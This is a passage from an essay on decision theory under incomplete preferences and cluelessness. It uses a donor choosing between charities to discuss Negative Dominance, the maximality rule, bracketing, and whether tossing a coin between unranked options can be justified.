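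However, Negative Dominance conflicts with averaging. Suppose a third charity, E, scores 7.5 on the first weighing and 6.5 on the second, and the donor can either fund E for certain or send a plain sealed envelope that is equally likely to contain A or B. The envelope averages 8 and 7, which is better than E on both weighings. But A is worse than E on the second weighing and B is worse than E on the first, so neither is better than E. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the envelope is not better than E.

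In Lederman's example, a shopper can gain four apples and lose two oranges, or gain four oranges and lose two apples, and cannot rank either trade against keeping what they have. An even chance of the two trades brings an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the shopper would gladly accept. But the shopper will actually get one of the two trades, neither of which they prefer to what they already have.

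Most theories of incomplete preferences represent a person's preferences with a set of utility functions and compare gambles by their expected utility on each function. These theories all satisfy the Independence axiom, which requires a preference for one gamble over another to hold when both are mixed with a third in the same proportions. Lederman proves that Independence and Negative Dominance are incompatible if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. He therefore develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence.

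Francis and Gustafsson would rather give up Negative Dominance. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. Another offers even odds of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts should prefer the first job, because it offers more of both on average. But they might not prefer it to either of the second job's possible packages, and Negative Dominance would then rule out preferring the first job.

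Both examples have the same structure, and which principle to keep depends on whether averages on each weighing are meaningful. Averages are clearly meaningful for lives saved or days of holiday. A donor who thinks restoring sight can only be judged as a whole, not scored, has less reason to give up Negative Dominance.

### Helping strangers without knowing who they are

Hare's *The Limits of Kindness* (2013) applies this kind of reasoning to ethics. It starts from the modest assumption that a decent person wants other people to be better off, other things being equal. When a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, Ann or Bill, this assumption can determine what the rescuer should do if they do not know who is where. It seems to offer little guidance if they do know, because other things are not equal when saving Bill means leaving Ann to die.

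Suppose Ann and Bill are stranded on separate beaches, one north and one south, and a rescuer can save only one of them. As far as the rescuer knows, each is equally likely to be on either beach. The rescuer can reach the south beach slightly sooner, in time to save whoever is there from losing a toe to frostbite. If the rescuer knew that Bill was on the south beach, saving his toe might not be enough to decide between his life and Ann's, just as the sore throat was not. But given the uncertainty, going south gives Ann and Bill each the same chance of rescue as going north, and each would be better off if rescued there. So anyone who wants each of them to be better off has a reason to go south and no reason to go north.

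The same reasoning applies when the groups differ in size. Suppose two of three strangers are on the south beach and one is on the north, and nothing indicates who is where. Each has a 2/3 chance of rescue if the rescuer goes south and a 1/3 chance if the rescuer goes north. The rescuer can conclude that going south is better for everyone without adding up different people's losses, so someone who shares Taurek's doubts about adding could accept this.

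The argument is harder to extend to strangers whose positions are known. Once the rescuer sees Ann alone on the north beach, going south is no longer better for Ann in any sense. A defender of the extension needs to explain why learning a name should not change what the rescuer does. The full-information argument supports the opposite conclusion, because the rescuer could have predicted that this knowledge would leave them with no preference.

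### Two people and two lives

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue from concern for each person that no options are unranked. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and a fair coin will decide which of these lives Dora and Emil will lead.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Dora is an artist, Emil a banker | Dora is a banker, Emil an artist |
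| Second | Both are artists, and Dora earns slightly more | Both are bankers |

The argument has four main steps:

1. If two outcomes differ only in that one person is an artist in one and a banker in the other, the outcomes are unranked. So one artist and one banker is unranked with two artists, and also with two bankers.
2. A small enough improvement does not change this, so Dora's extra pay leaves two artists unranked with one artist and one banker.
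3. Neither result of the second lottery is therefore better than either result of the first. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is not better.
4. But both lotteries give Dora and Emil an even chance of each life, and the second also offers Dora extra pay if she is an artist. It is better for Dora and just as good for Emil, so it is better overall.

The last two steps contradict each other. If the other principles are right, the two lives cannot be unranked after all.

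Step 4 relies on a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. When the choice does not affect anyone's chance of existing, one lottery is better than another if it gives someone a higher chance of a life at least as good as some given life, and gives nobody a lower chance of a life at least as good as any given life. This is stochastic dominance applied to each person separately. It is weaker than it may look because it doesn't assume anything about how much risk people should accept.

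The argument can be adapted to challenge other claims that outcomes are unranked. If never being born replaces the banker's life, the first lottery creates exactly one person and the second creates two or none. The argument then counts against the view that a world with an added person can be unranked with the same world without that person. If whole groups replace Dora and Emil, the argument also applies to people who can rank any two lives but can't rank, for example, a more equal society against a richer one.

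### What a defender of unranked options can give up

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to reject. Someone could claim that two artists are better than one artist and one banker because equality is good, or worse because variety is good. But the argument needs only one example in which these considerations don't settle the ranking, and making the first lottery's results better or worse can often avoid such objections.

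Rejecting Personal Good is more promising, because some people already do so for other reasons. Tarsney and colleagues mention egalitarians who would prefer a coin toss that leaves two people equally well off or equally badly off to a toss in which the winner does slightly better still and the loser gets nothing. Others, like Henning and Stone, doubt that a mere chance is good for anyone. Bader has told Tarsney and colleagues that he would give up Personal Good. The drawback is having to say that a lottery can be better for one person, worse for nobody, and yet no better overall. None of these reasons is obviously connected with unranked options either.

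Tarsney and colleagues consider Negative Dominance the most natural principle for a defender to reject. The donor's scores show how rejecting it works. Each artist's life scores 10 and 5, each banker's life 6 and 9, and the improved artist's life 11 and 6, and the donor adds up both people's scores.

| Lottery | Total on heads | Total on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 and 14 | 16 and 14 | 16 and 14 |
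| Second | 21 and 11 | 12 and 18 | 16.5 and 14.5 |

Each result of the second lottery is unranked with the results of the first, but the second lottery is better on average on both weighings. Steps 1 and 2 and Personal Good all hold, and only Negative Dominance fails. So the argument can't show that unranked lives are incoherent, but it does show what someone who believes in them must accept.

Those who give up Negative Dominance can keep a weaker version, which requires that for every acceptable way of filling the gaps in the ranking, some result of the better lottery is better than some result of the other. If the first weighing gets a share *w*, two artists beat the first lottery when *w* is above 3/8, and two bankers beat it when *w* is below 1/2, so at least one of them always beats it. This fits Broome's view that unranked options are cases of vagueness, because the second lottery definitely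 has a better result, even though it is indefinite which one.

Abandoning Negative Dominance is a problem mainly for people who think it is permissible to leave the bonus behind. Under Competitiveness, the left envelope is permissible because it is not worse whichever way the coin falls. The requirement behind this is stronger than Negative Dominance, so anyone who abandons Negative Dominance has to abandon it too. Tarsney and colleagues name Schoenfield, Doody, and Bales and colleagues among those whose views we would then have to reject.

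Negative Dominance and Personal Good also conflict when everything can be ranked, provided there is no limit on how many people might exist. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery that gives everyone who might exist a 2/3 chance of a good life if they do exist, but always creates one more bad life than good lives. A second lottery swaps good and bad, so each person has only a 1/3 chance of a good life if they exist, but there is always one more good life than bad lives. The first lottery is better for each person, but the second is certain to have the better total. One of the two principles must therefore fail somewhere even if every pair of lives can be ranked, which makes it less attractive to try to save both by claiming that all options can be ranked.

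### Choosing between gifts with uncertain results

If the two gifts are unranked and the donor knows what each will fund, the donor may still fund either charity. But when the donor doesn't know what each gift will fund, one gift may rank above the other even if the two would be unranked whichever way they turned out. A donor who tosses a coin between the two envelopes loses half a point on average, however the charities' benefits are weighed, and gains nothing in return. Sending the better envelope without a second toss isn't unfair to the patients, because the first toss already gave both charities an even chance.

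In practice, the opaque boxes may be intermediaries. Suppose two funds will each pass the donor's money to A or B, with even odds, and one charges a lower fee. By stochastic dominance, the donor should use the cheaper fund. The objection based on full information applies only if the funds are sure to choose different charities. If they choose independently, they will back the same charity half the time, and in those cases the cheaper fund will do more good. The more expensive fund is then no longer competitive, because it is worse in some cases and better in none. Bales and colleagues also find it plausible that a competitive option is required when the alternatives are not competitive. On that principle too, the donor should use the cheaper fund.

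A small improvement can rule out an option only when it applies whichever charity receives the money and the donor has little idea which charity that will be. If one fund almost always supports eye clinics and the other almost always supports mental health services, the funds remain unranked even if one charges a slightly lower fee.

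## What follows when a donor cannot tell which option does more good overall?

The donor with two sealed envelopes knew the odds of each charity getting the money and what each would achieve with it. Most donors know less. Someone who regains their sight may have children, start a business or vote in a close election, and the effects will go on long after the operation. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that anyone who judges actions by their consequences must count all of these effects but can foresee hardly any of them.

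Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) illustrates the worry with the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

### Unknown effects that cancel out

The distant effects of an act don't fade away, as Hilary Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness*. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which can change which child one of them conceives that night. Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a result of your help.

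Good and bad effects don't balance out in the end, either. If each later effect is equally likely to add or subtract one point of value, the total will be about 8 points from zero on average after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will have better total consequences than another.

But people have to choose based on what they can expect, and unknown effects of this kind cancel out in expectation. Helping the woman could lead to a murderous dictator, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. Likewise, Kühberger had no reason to think that saving the boy was more likely to lead to catastrophe than leaving him to drown. The action with the better foreseeable effects therefore has the higher expected value.

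Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know nothing about a book's cover, you might give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the cover is either red or not, or 1/10, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. The two stories about the dictator mirror each other exactly, so it would be arbitrary to consider either more likely. That seems right, and it means that ordinary ignorance about the distant future does not stop the donor from comparing charities, and that A and B are still tied if they were tied before.

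### Unknown effects that nobody can weigh

Greaves thinks other cases are much harder. In these complex cases, there are reasons to think the unforeseeable effects of one action will tend to be better and reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, both directly and by affecting how many children parents later decide to have. Some argue that the world has too many people, and others that it has too few. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, a donor who finds both reasonable cannot assume that they are equally strong and that the effects on population cancel out.

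The unknown effects therefore leave the gifts unranked as prospects, not tied. If the gifts were tied, adding one bed net to either would settle the choice, but an extra net doesn't help the donor weigh the arguments about population.

### The representor and the maximality rule

Standard decision theory assumes that the donor's beliefs fit a single probability function, which assigns an exact probability to every possibility. For complex cases, Greaves explores replacing this function with a set of functions, called a *representor*. The set contains all the functions that the evidence supports equally well.

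Suppose a gift to A does 10 points of direct good and has a side effect worth 40 points if it turns out well and −40 if it turns out badly. The chance that it turns out well is 60% on one probability function and 40% on another, so the gift's expected value is 10 + 24 − 16 = 18 on the first and 10 + 16 − 24 = 2 on the second. A gift to B does a predictable 9 points of good. The donor could also make one of two other gifts, F and G.

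| Option | First function | Second function | Does another option do better on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | No |
| B | 9 | 9 | No |
| F | 12 | 1 | Yes, A |
| G | 10 | 4 | No |
| Let the money lapse | 0 | 0 | Yes, all four gifts |

Under the *maximality rule*, an option is impermissible only if some other option has a higher expected value on every function in the representor. The rule permits A, B and G but excludes F and letting the money lapse. It excludes F even though F's range (1 to 12) overlaps with A's (2 to 18), because A is better on every function.

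A weakness of the rule is that it permits G, even though G is not the best option on either function. A stricter rule would permit only options that are best on at least one function. In the competition essay, Thornley argues that some mixture is preferable to any gift like G.

Other rules have worse problems. Greaves considers a rule that permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any function. This rule would forbid every option in the table, but the donor has to do something. Another rule selects the option whose lowest expected value across the functions is highest, which here is B. It would select B even if A's expected value on the first function were a million. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely does not require it.

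The maximality rule can also permit people to pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. A second bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule permits someone to refuse each bet, because each has an expected loss at some probabilities in that range. As with value pumps, planning the two choices together avoids the problem.

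### A malaria charity and a wish-granting charity

Mogensen applies the rule to a comparison that seems easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. In 2018, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation needed between $757 and $3,197 to achieve something as good as preventing a young child's death. If only these effects count, the malaria charity is far better.

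But both gifts also affect the distant future. Preventing deaths may increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation, and either could slightly change the chance that humanity dies out. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. An effect too small to measure could therefore outweigh the good of preventing those deaths. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable representor would include at least one function that gives the wish charity the higher expected value, so someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer the malaria charity.

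In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) assign invented numbers to the example. They suppose that each gift affects one child, as well as future people, who do badly if natural resources run out.

| Beneficiary | Malaria gift | Wish gift |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child with a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future people, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
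| Future people, if resources last | 50 | 50 |

With the wish gift, the chance that resources run out is 30%, so the expected total is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. With the malaria gift, suppose the chance could be anything from 20% to 80%. The expected total then ranges from 30 down to −60, and the gifts are unranked. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but then the malaria gift could never be better for future people than the wish gift, so the donor would not be clueless about them.)

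If the malaria gift raises the chance of running out by more than six percentage points, the wish gift is better. The malaria gift would be better on every function only if it did more than 76 points of direct good instead of 10. Even if the malaria charity became seven times as effective, it would still be unranked with the wish charity.

Mogensen admits that his case rests largely on intuition and that he cannot prove a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out. He does not insist on the maximality rule either. He is even inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct, but says he does not know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

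He also notices that other charities could change the result. If the wish charity does well on a function because that function predicts harm from overpopulation, a family-planning charity probably does even better on it. The wish charity might then not be best on any function. The maximality rule could still permit it, like G, but the stricter rule would not.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

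Mogensen's conclusion concerns a few comparisons. In June 2026, DiGiovanni put forward a three-premise argument that covers every pair of actions:

1. To prefer A to B on impartial altruistic grounds, you need a reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. Otherwise the preference is arbitrary.
2. If your understanding of the possible consequences is too coarse, you have no reason to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower, or equal.
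3. Everyone's understanding of total consequences is that coarse, whichever two actions they compare.

So nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds. The first premise requires only that people have some basis for an expectation about what their idealised self would conclude, not that they know it.

The third premise depends on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. People have never thought of some possible outcomes, and they imagine others too vaguely to evaluate them. "Humanity settles other planets", for example, could describe a wonderful future or a terrible one. DiGiovanni adds that altruists keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions, and probably have more to discover. We can't assume that the unknown considerations balance out, because each discovery changes what we should expect from the rest.

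DiGiovanni accepts that people can still compare options by limited aims, such as getting to work. They understand how a bus gets them there and have taken it many times before, so the remaining gaps in their knowledge are too small to affect the comparison. Effects on everyone who will ever live are different, because nobody has a record of predicting them successfully.

Being forced to choose does not create a ranking, but some critics reply that the donor can still make a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that an intuitive guess is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, not a tie-breaker for when the evidence runs out. The guess may reflect something about the world, or only which possibilities happened to come to mind. Like a small improvement to A, it can count slightly in A's favour and still leave A and B unranked.

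### Are some actions plainly better?

Richard Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, rejects the argument for cluelessness because its conclusion is harder to believe than its premises. We can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would make the world worse, and he thinks anyone who has reasoned their way out of that belief should suspect a mistake in the reasoning. He also distinguishes cluelessness from difficulty. He is often unsure which action would be best but thinks further inquiry might help, whereas someone clueless has to say that no realistic amount of inquiry would.

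Participants in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online discussion held in August 2026, looked for other counterexamples. One participant compared killing a hundred useful researchers with giving them money that would otherwise pay for torture. DiGiovanni agreed that giving the money is obviously preferable, all things considered, but denied that its total consequences make it preferable. On this view, we are certain because of norms against killing and cruelty. Someone asked whether DiGiovanni had ever taken an action that was preferable on impartial grounds, and DiGiovanni answered, "I think no".

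DiGiovanni's distinction explains why we can be so sure that the murders would be wrong, but it does not fully answer Chappell. Someone who opposes nuclear war usually believes that the war would be bad for the world, not only that starting it would be cruel. DiGiovanni considers such beliefs unreliable, because a judgment about total consequences is only as reliable as the judgments about each consequence. This seriously challenges confidence about the distant future. But the third premise covers every pair of actions, and it is much easier to believe that people are clueless about most pairs than about all of them.

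This dispute matters less than it may seem for a donor considering a coin toss, because even if nuclear war is plainly worse than peace, restoring sight may be neither better nor worse than treating depression.

Aldred and Tremlett report that the 76 essays in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument did not significantly change the judges' minds, and that the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument succeeds, because the judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*. All three had already argued that cluelessness is a serious problem. The judges did see promise in the winning essays, two of which propose ways to choose without a coin.

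### What room is left for a coin?

DiGiovanni argues that the donor can't justifiably prefer either gift on impartial grounds, but tossing a coin doesn't require a preference. If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, a donor judging only by total consequences may toss the coin, but may also let the money lapse.

The donor therefore has to narrow the choice first using other norms, such as honesty and compassion. Compassion for people who need help now is a reason not to let the money lapse. It also favours preventing a child's death over granting a wish, so a compassionate donor should not toss a coin between those charities, even if their total consequences are unranked. Compassion may not favour either sight or relief from depression over the other, in which case the donor can still toss a coin.

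A clueless donor can be almost certain that one gift will turn out far better than the other, and that a coin toss gives no indication of which. But the donor may have no better way to choose, so this is a reason to look for one rather than an objection to tossing a coin.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can judge

Many people would ignore the distant effects and choose by the ones they understand. Kollin and colleagues develop this idea into a theory called *bracketing*, which has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor looks at each beneficiary separately, sets aside those for whom it is unclear which gift is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one gift is clearly better overall, and chooses what is best for them.

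In the example with the two children, both versions favour the malaria gift. The donor cannot tell which gift is better for future people, or for any group that includes them. That leaves the two children, for whom the malaria gift does 10 points of good and the wish gift does 1.

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can recommend an option that does worse than another however things turn out. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), a competition entry published under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version. According to Aldred and Tremlett, its main argument is that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On this view, if one person has a clear complaint against a choice and nobody else has a clear complaint against either option, a verdict about the whole group should not override that person's complaint.

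Both versions can rank options in a circle, which exposes the donor to value pumps, where a series of choices leads to a loss. Kollin and colleagues avoid such losses by extending bracketing to whole series of choices. Deciding what to set aside is a more practical difficulty. DiGiovanni, who helped to develop the theory, doubts that the most plausible versions will guide action, because a gift to the malaria charity also seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is unclear how these effects balance.

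If bracketing works, it rules out letting the money lapse, because both charities clearly help patients who are alive now. But it does not settle the choice between A and B. After setting aside the distant future, the donor still has to compare sight with relief from depression, and if those benefits are unranked, they may toss a coin. Bracketing therefore makes the coin toss unnecessary only when one option's near-term effects are clearly better.

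### Grading the comparison

Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place with *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, objects that too little disagreement can stop the maximality rule from ranking one gift above another. If A does much better under a thousand probability functions and B does slightly better under one, the rule treats the gifts as it would if the functions were evenly split. According to Aldred and Tremlett, Vinding would instead let one action be preferable to another to a greater or lesser degree.

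One formula that Vinding offers as an illustration subtracts the midpoint of one option's range of expected values from the midpoint of the other's, then divides the result by half the combined width of the two ranges. In the earlier table, A ranges from 2 to 18, so its midpoint is 10 and its width is 16. B is exactly 9, so its width is zero. The degree to which A is preferable is therefore (10 − 9)/8, or about 0.13. One more point of direct good for A would raise this to 0.25, so even a small improvement to A always makes it more preferable.

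The formula is weak because it depends on the ends of the ranges, which are the hardest part to estimate. The malaria gift's value ranges from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15, and the wish gift is worth 6, so the formula favours the wish gift to a degree of 21/45, or about 0.47. But if the chance of running out of resources is 10% to 60% instead of 20% to 80%, the malaria gift's value ranges from −30 to 45. Its midpoint is then 7.5, and the formula slightly favours it. Clifton, as a judge, similarly objected that the boundaries of a representor are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice. He also objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse which one the formula favours.

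These objections weaken the formula more than the basic idea. If nearly all the evidence favours A, a donor seems to have more reason to fund A than to toss a coin. But a degree of 0.13 that could easily be −0.13 gives the donor little reason to prefer either option. A donor who accepts graded comparisons could follow them when they are large and toss a coin when they are close to zero.

### Acting on a best guess

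Chappell thinks people should use their best judgment rather than suspend it. He proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-term effects too. Saving lives, for example, generally leaves people better able to help themselves and others. He allows for many exceptions but thinks it would be strange to expect most short-term goods to turn out badly.

A commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgment more than that of someone who thought nuclear war was good for the world, or more than a coin flip. Chappell replied that people have to look at the arguments and judge for themselves, because no neutral procedure can settle this, just as none can show that we should expect the future to resemble the past.

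His reply is a fair answer to someone who demands proof, but it does not show that guesses about the distant future are better than chance. Donors can check their hunches about next year's operations, but they cannot check hunches about the next thousand years.

A donor with no other way to choose between A and B has little reason to toss a coin rather than follow a guess. Both methods are permissible if DiGiovanni is right, and following the guess is better if Chappell is right. The donor therefore loses nothing in expectation by following the guess, unless it is really a prejudice, which a coin toss would help to keep out. But a guess about the distant future is a much weaker reason to neglect people who clearly need help now, because neglecting them goes against the donor's compassion.

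### Keeping the money for later

A donor who has no idea which gift is better might save the money until someone knows more. Vinding recommends researching how to compare options and building up money and skills that altruists can use in many ways. One participant in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* found it absurd that trying to become less clueless might be no better than acting at random.

Yet saving also has unknown consequences. Investing the money affects other people in the meantime, and whoever eventually spends it may do harm. The same participant acknowledged that learning more can widen a range of probabilities. Mogensen reports that the maximality rule sometimes permits people to avoid free information. DiGiovanni was not persuaded that building up resources has better total consequences than doing nothing.

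Waiting can still be worthwhile if the donor may soon learn which charity's treatments work better. But an evaluation published soon won't show how either gift will affect the world in a thousand years, so a donor who waits to learn that may never give.

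## Can tossing a coin be better than the options it chooses between?

Before the coin lands, the plan "fund A if heads, B if tails" is worth the average of the two gifts on each weighing. A scores 10 on the first weighing and 5 on the second, and B scores 6 and 9, so the toss scores 8 and 7. The toss can't beat both gifts on either weighing, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from. It scores lower than A on the first weighing and higher on the second, and the reverse is true for B, so it is unranked with each gift, just as they are with each other. If A and B were tied, the toss would be worth exactly as much as either.

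But a toss can be better than a third option when neither of the gifts is. Charity E, the example used against Negative Dominance, scores 7.5 and 6.5, so the toss beats it on both weighings, although neither A nor B does. If the donor can choose only A, B or E, all three are maximal. If the donor can also toss a coin between A and B, E is no longer maximal. The coin doesn't have to be fair, since the toss beats E as long as A's chance is between 3/8 and 5/8.

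### A hundred lives or one

Thornley used this effect against DiGiovanni's argument in the essay that won the August 2026 competition. Thornley imagines an agent who is clueless about a proposition X. The agent's representor, the set of probability functions that the evidence supports, includes one on which X is less than 1% likely and another on which it is more than 99% likely. The agent can choose an option that saves 100 people if X is true, an option that saves 100 people if X is false, or an option that saves one person for sure. The table shows how many lives each option saves on average.

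| Option | X is 0.5% likely | X is 50% likely | X is 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither gamble beats saving one person on every function, so according to DiGiovanni's first premise, the agent is not justified in preferring either gamble to the sure rescue. Thornley finds this implausible even without a coin, because on any function where one gamble does worse than saving one person, the other does far better. If only the consequences matter, saving just one person seems wrong, so the agent must be justified in preferring at least one of the gambles.

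*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) includes a similar axiom, called "mixingness". Roughly, if a mixture of several options is desirable, at least one of those options must be desirable too, though the axiom doesn't identify which one. But DiGiovanni could accept that saving one person is a poor choice and still ask which gamble the agent should prefer to it, and why.

Thornley uses the coin to argue more rigorously that some preferences are justified. Tossing it saves 50 lives on average however likely X is, so it beats saving one person for sure on every function in your representor. The argument also needs two principles. The first is that if one option beats another on every such function, you can expect your idealised self to rank it higher. The second is that if you can expect that, you are justified in preferring it. So you are justified in preferring the coin toss to saving one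 person.

To insist that we are clueless about every pair of actions, including pairs in which one is a coin toss, DiGiovanni would have to call two options unranked even though one has the higher expected value on every function the evidence supports. Thornley's example is a good reason not to do that. It is less clear whether real choices include options like the sure rescue.

### Raiffa's coin

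Howard Raiffa noticed in 1961 that a coin toss can turn ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown, into risk, where they are known. Saito (2014) explains in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* that Raiffa was responding to Daniel Ellsberg's observation that people prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture. Raiffa advised tossing a fair coin and betting on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. The chance of a match is then exactly one half, whichever colour is drawn from the unknown urn.

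The same is true of the hundred lives. The toss has a 50% chance of saving 100 people whether or not X is true. The agent doesn't need a view about X to see that this is better than saving one.

For some people, a toss can be better than both of the options it chooses between. Someone who judges each option by its lowest score would give A 5, B 6 and the toss 7. A lottery that gives A a 3/8 chance would be better still, because it scores 7.5 on both weighings. People who value fair chances can also prefer a toss to either result, but for a reason unrelated to hedging.

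Saito points out that Raiffa evaluates the toss separately for each colour of ball. One could equally evaluate it for each side of the coin. If the coin lands heads, you have a bet on red in an urn whose contents you don't know, the kind of bet you wanted to avoid. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, develop a theory of people who think this way. Their example is a coin toss between a bet on the temperature in Athens and one on the temperature in Beijing. However the coin lands, you end up with one of those bets, and until it lands you have two unfamiliar cities to think about instead of one. According to Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, anyone whose choices are dynamically consistent will be indifferent to a toss made before the uncertainty resolves.

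This is a problem for people who toss a coin to protect themselves against the worst case. It doesn't affect Thornley's calculation, because on any one probability function the average is 50 lives whether the coin lands before or after the agent learns about X. The calculation assumes only that the coin toss is independent of X.

Few people think of Raiffa's hedge for themselves. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) let people bet on white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. Tossing a coin between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, so it beats betting on white. Some participants could ask the experimenters to toss the coin for them, and 26% did. The share was 55% among those who first watched two short videos, one explaining the hedge and the other pointing out that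 the odds are unknown once the coin has landed. The share betting on white was 37% without the videos and 23% with them.

The videos did not make white less popular among other participants, who had to imagine tossing a coin themselves. In this group, 45% chose white without the videos and 58% with them, although that difference could be due to chance. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that some people want a device to carry out the toss for them because they can't commit to the result themselves. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will want to toss again as soon as the coin has landed.

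### The general result

Thornley's example illustrates a general result. If an option is not best on any function in the representor, then some mixed option beats it on every function. The game theorist David Pearce proved a version of this in 1984 for players who are unsure what their opponents will do. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, notes that the statistician Abraham Wald had found a related result in the 1940s.

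The donor's scores show why it works. Suppose a critic defends charity E by choosing the share *w* that the first weighing gets, and the donor then names a better gift. A leads E by 4*w* − 1.5 points, and B leads E by 2.5 − 4*w*. The critic does best by choosing *w* = 1/2, where both leads are 0.5, because any other share makes one of them larger. So a donor who hears the choice first can always name a gift that beats E by at least half a point.

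If the donor has to choose first, the critic can answer either A or B with a weighing on which it loses to E. But by the maxmin theorem, in such a contest a donor who can use a chance device does just as well going first as going second. Here, tossing a fair coin between A and B beats E by half a point on both weighings.

Pearce's proof assumes a finite number of options, and *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* extends it to infinite sets that are compact, which roughly means that they are bounded and include their own limits. The result also requires the representor to be closed and convex. Convex means that if the representor contains two probability functions, it also contains every weighted average of them.

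Without convexity the result can fail. The compromise gift C, which scores 9 and 8, is not best on either of the donor's weighings, but no toss between A and B beats it on both. The toss would have to give A more than a 3/4 chance to beat C on the first weighing and less than a 1/4 chance to beat it on the second. If the weighings in between are acceptable too, C is best whenever *w* is between 1/4 and 3/4. Either way, the coin gives the donor no reason to reject C. So it matters whether an option is second best only on two extreme views or also on every reasonable view in between.

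The result narrows the gap between the maximality rule and the stricter rule, which permits only options that are best on at least one probability function. Isaac Levi proposed the stricter rule in 1974 under the name "E-admissibility". In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, he argues that comparing options in pairs is not always enough to evaluate a choice. Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that the two rules agree when there are only two options or when people may choose at random. When the donor's gifts were worth 18 and 2 (A), 9 and 9 (B), and 10 and 4 (G) on two probability functions, the maximality rule permitted G. A fair toss between A and B is worth 13.5 and 5.5, more than G on both functions, so a donor with a coin should not choose G.

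### Why the essay does not recommend tossing

Thornley uses the toss to rule out the sure rescue, but doesn't advise the agent to toss. Thornley instead recommends choosing an option that is the *only* best one on some function in the representor, such as either gamble on 100 lives. No alternative can beat such an option on every function, because each does worse on the function where that option is best. This is true of mixed options too, since an average that includes any value below the best is itself below the best.

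A toss can never be the only best option on a function, because whenever it is among the best, so are the options it chooses between. Another option may therefore be better than the toss on every function without being better than either of those options on every function. Suppose the agent could save 60 people for sure. This is better than the toss on every function, because the toss saves 50 on average on each one. But it isn't better than either gamble on every function, because each gamble saves almost 100 people on some of them.

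The donor faces the same danger with gift C. The toss between A and B scores 8 on the first weighing and 7 on the second, and C beats it by a point on both. Surprisingly, the donor may fund either A or B, but shouldn't let a coin decide between them while C is available. This is because A is a good choice for someone who trusts the first weighing, and B for someone who trusts the second. A donor who trusts neither enough to follow it loses the advantage of both by tossing, and would do better with C, the compromise.

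To find an option that is uniquely best under some probability function, Thornley suggests asking what probabilities you would give if forced to name numbers, then choosing the option with the highest expected value under those probabilities. If several options tie, you can change a probability slightly, for instance from 80% to 79.999%, until one wins. Thornley concludes that this brings clueless agents "almost back to where we began", since they would pick a probability function and maximise expected value.

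A commenter objected that the behaviour may be similar but the justification is different. Someone with precise beliefs thinks they have chosen the best option, and must use the same probabilities every time. A clueless agent who follows Thornley's rule knows only that they haven't chosen against their reasons, and may use a different function for the next decision. Thornley agreed that "almost back" may have been an overstatement. A donor who switches functions between decisions is exposed to value pumps, so keeping the same one is safer.

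### A plan you prefer with results you don't

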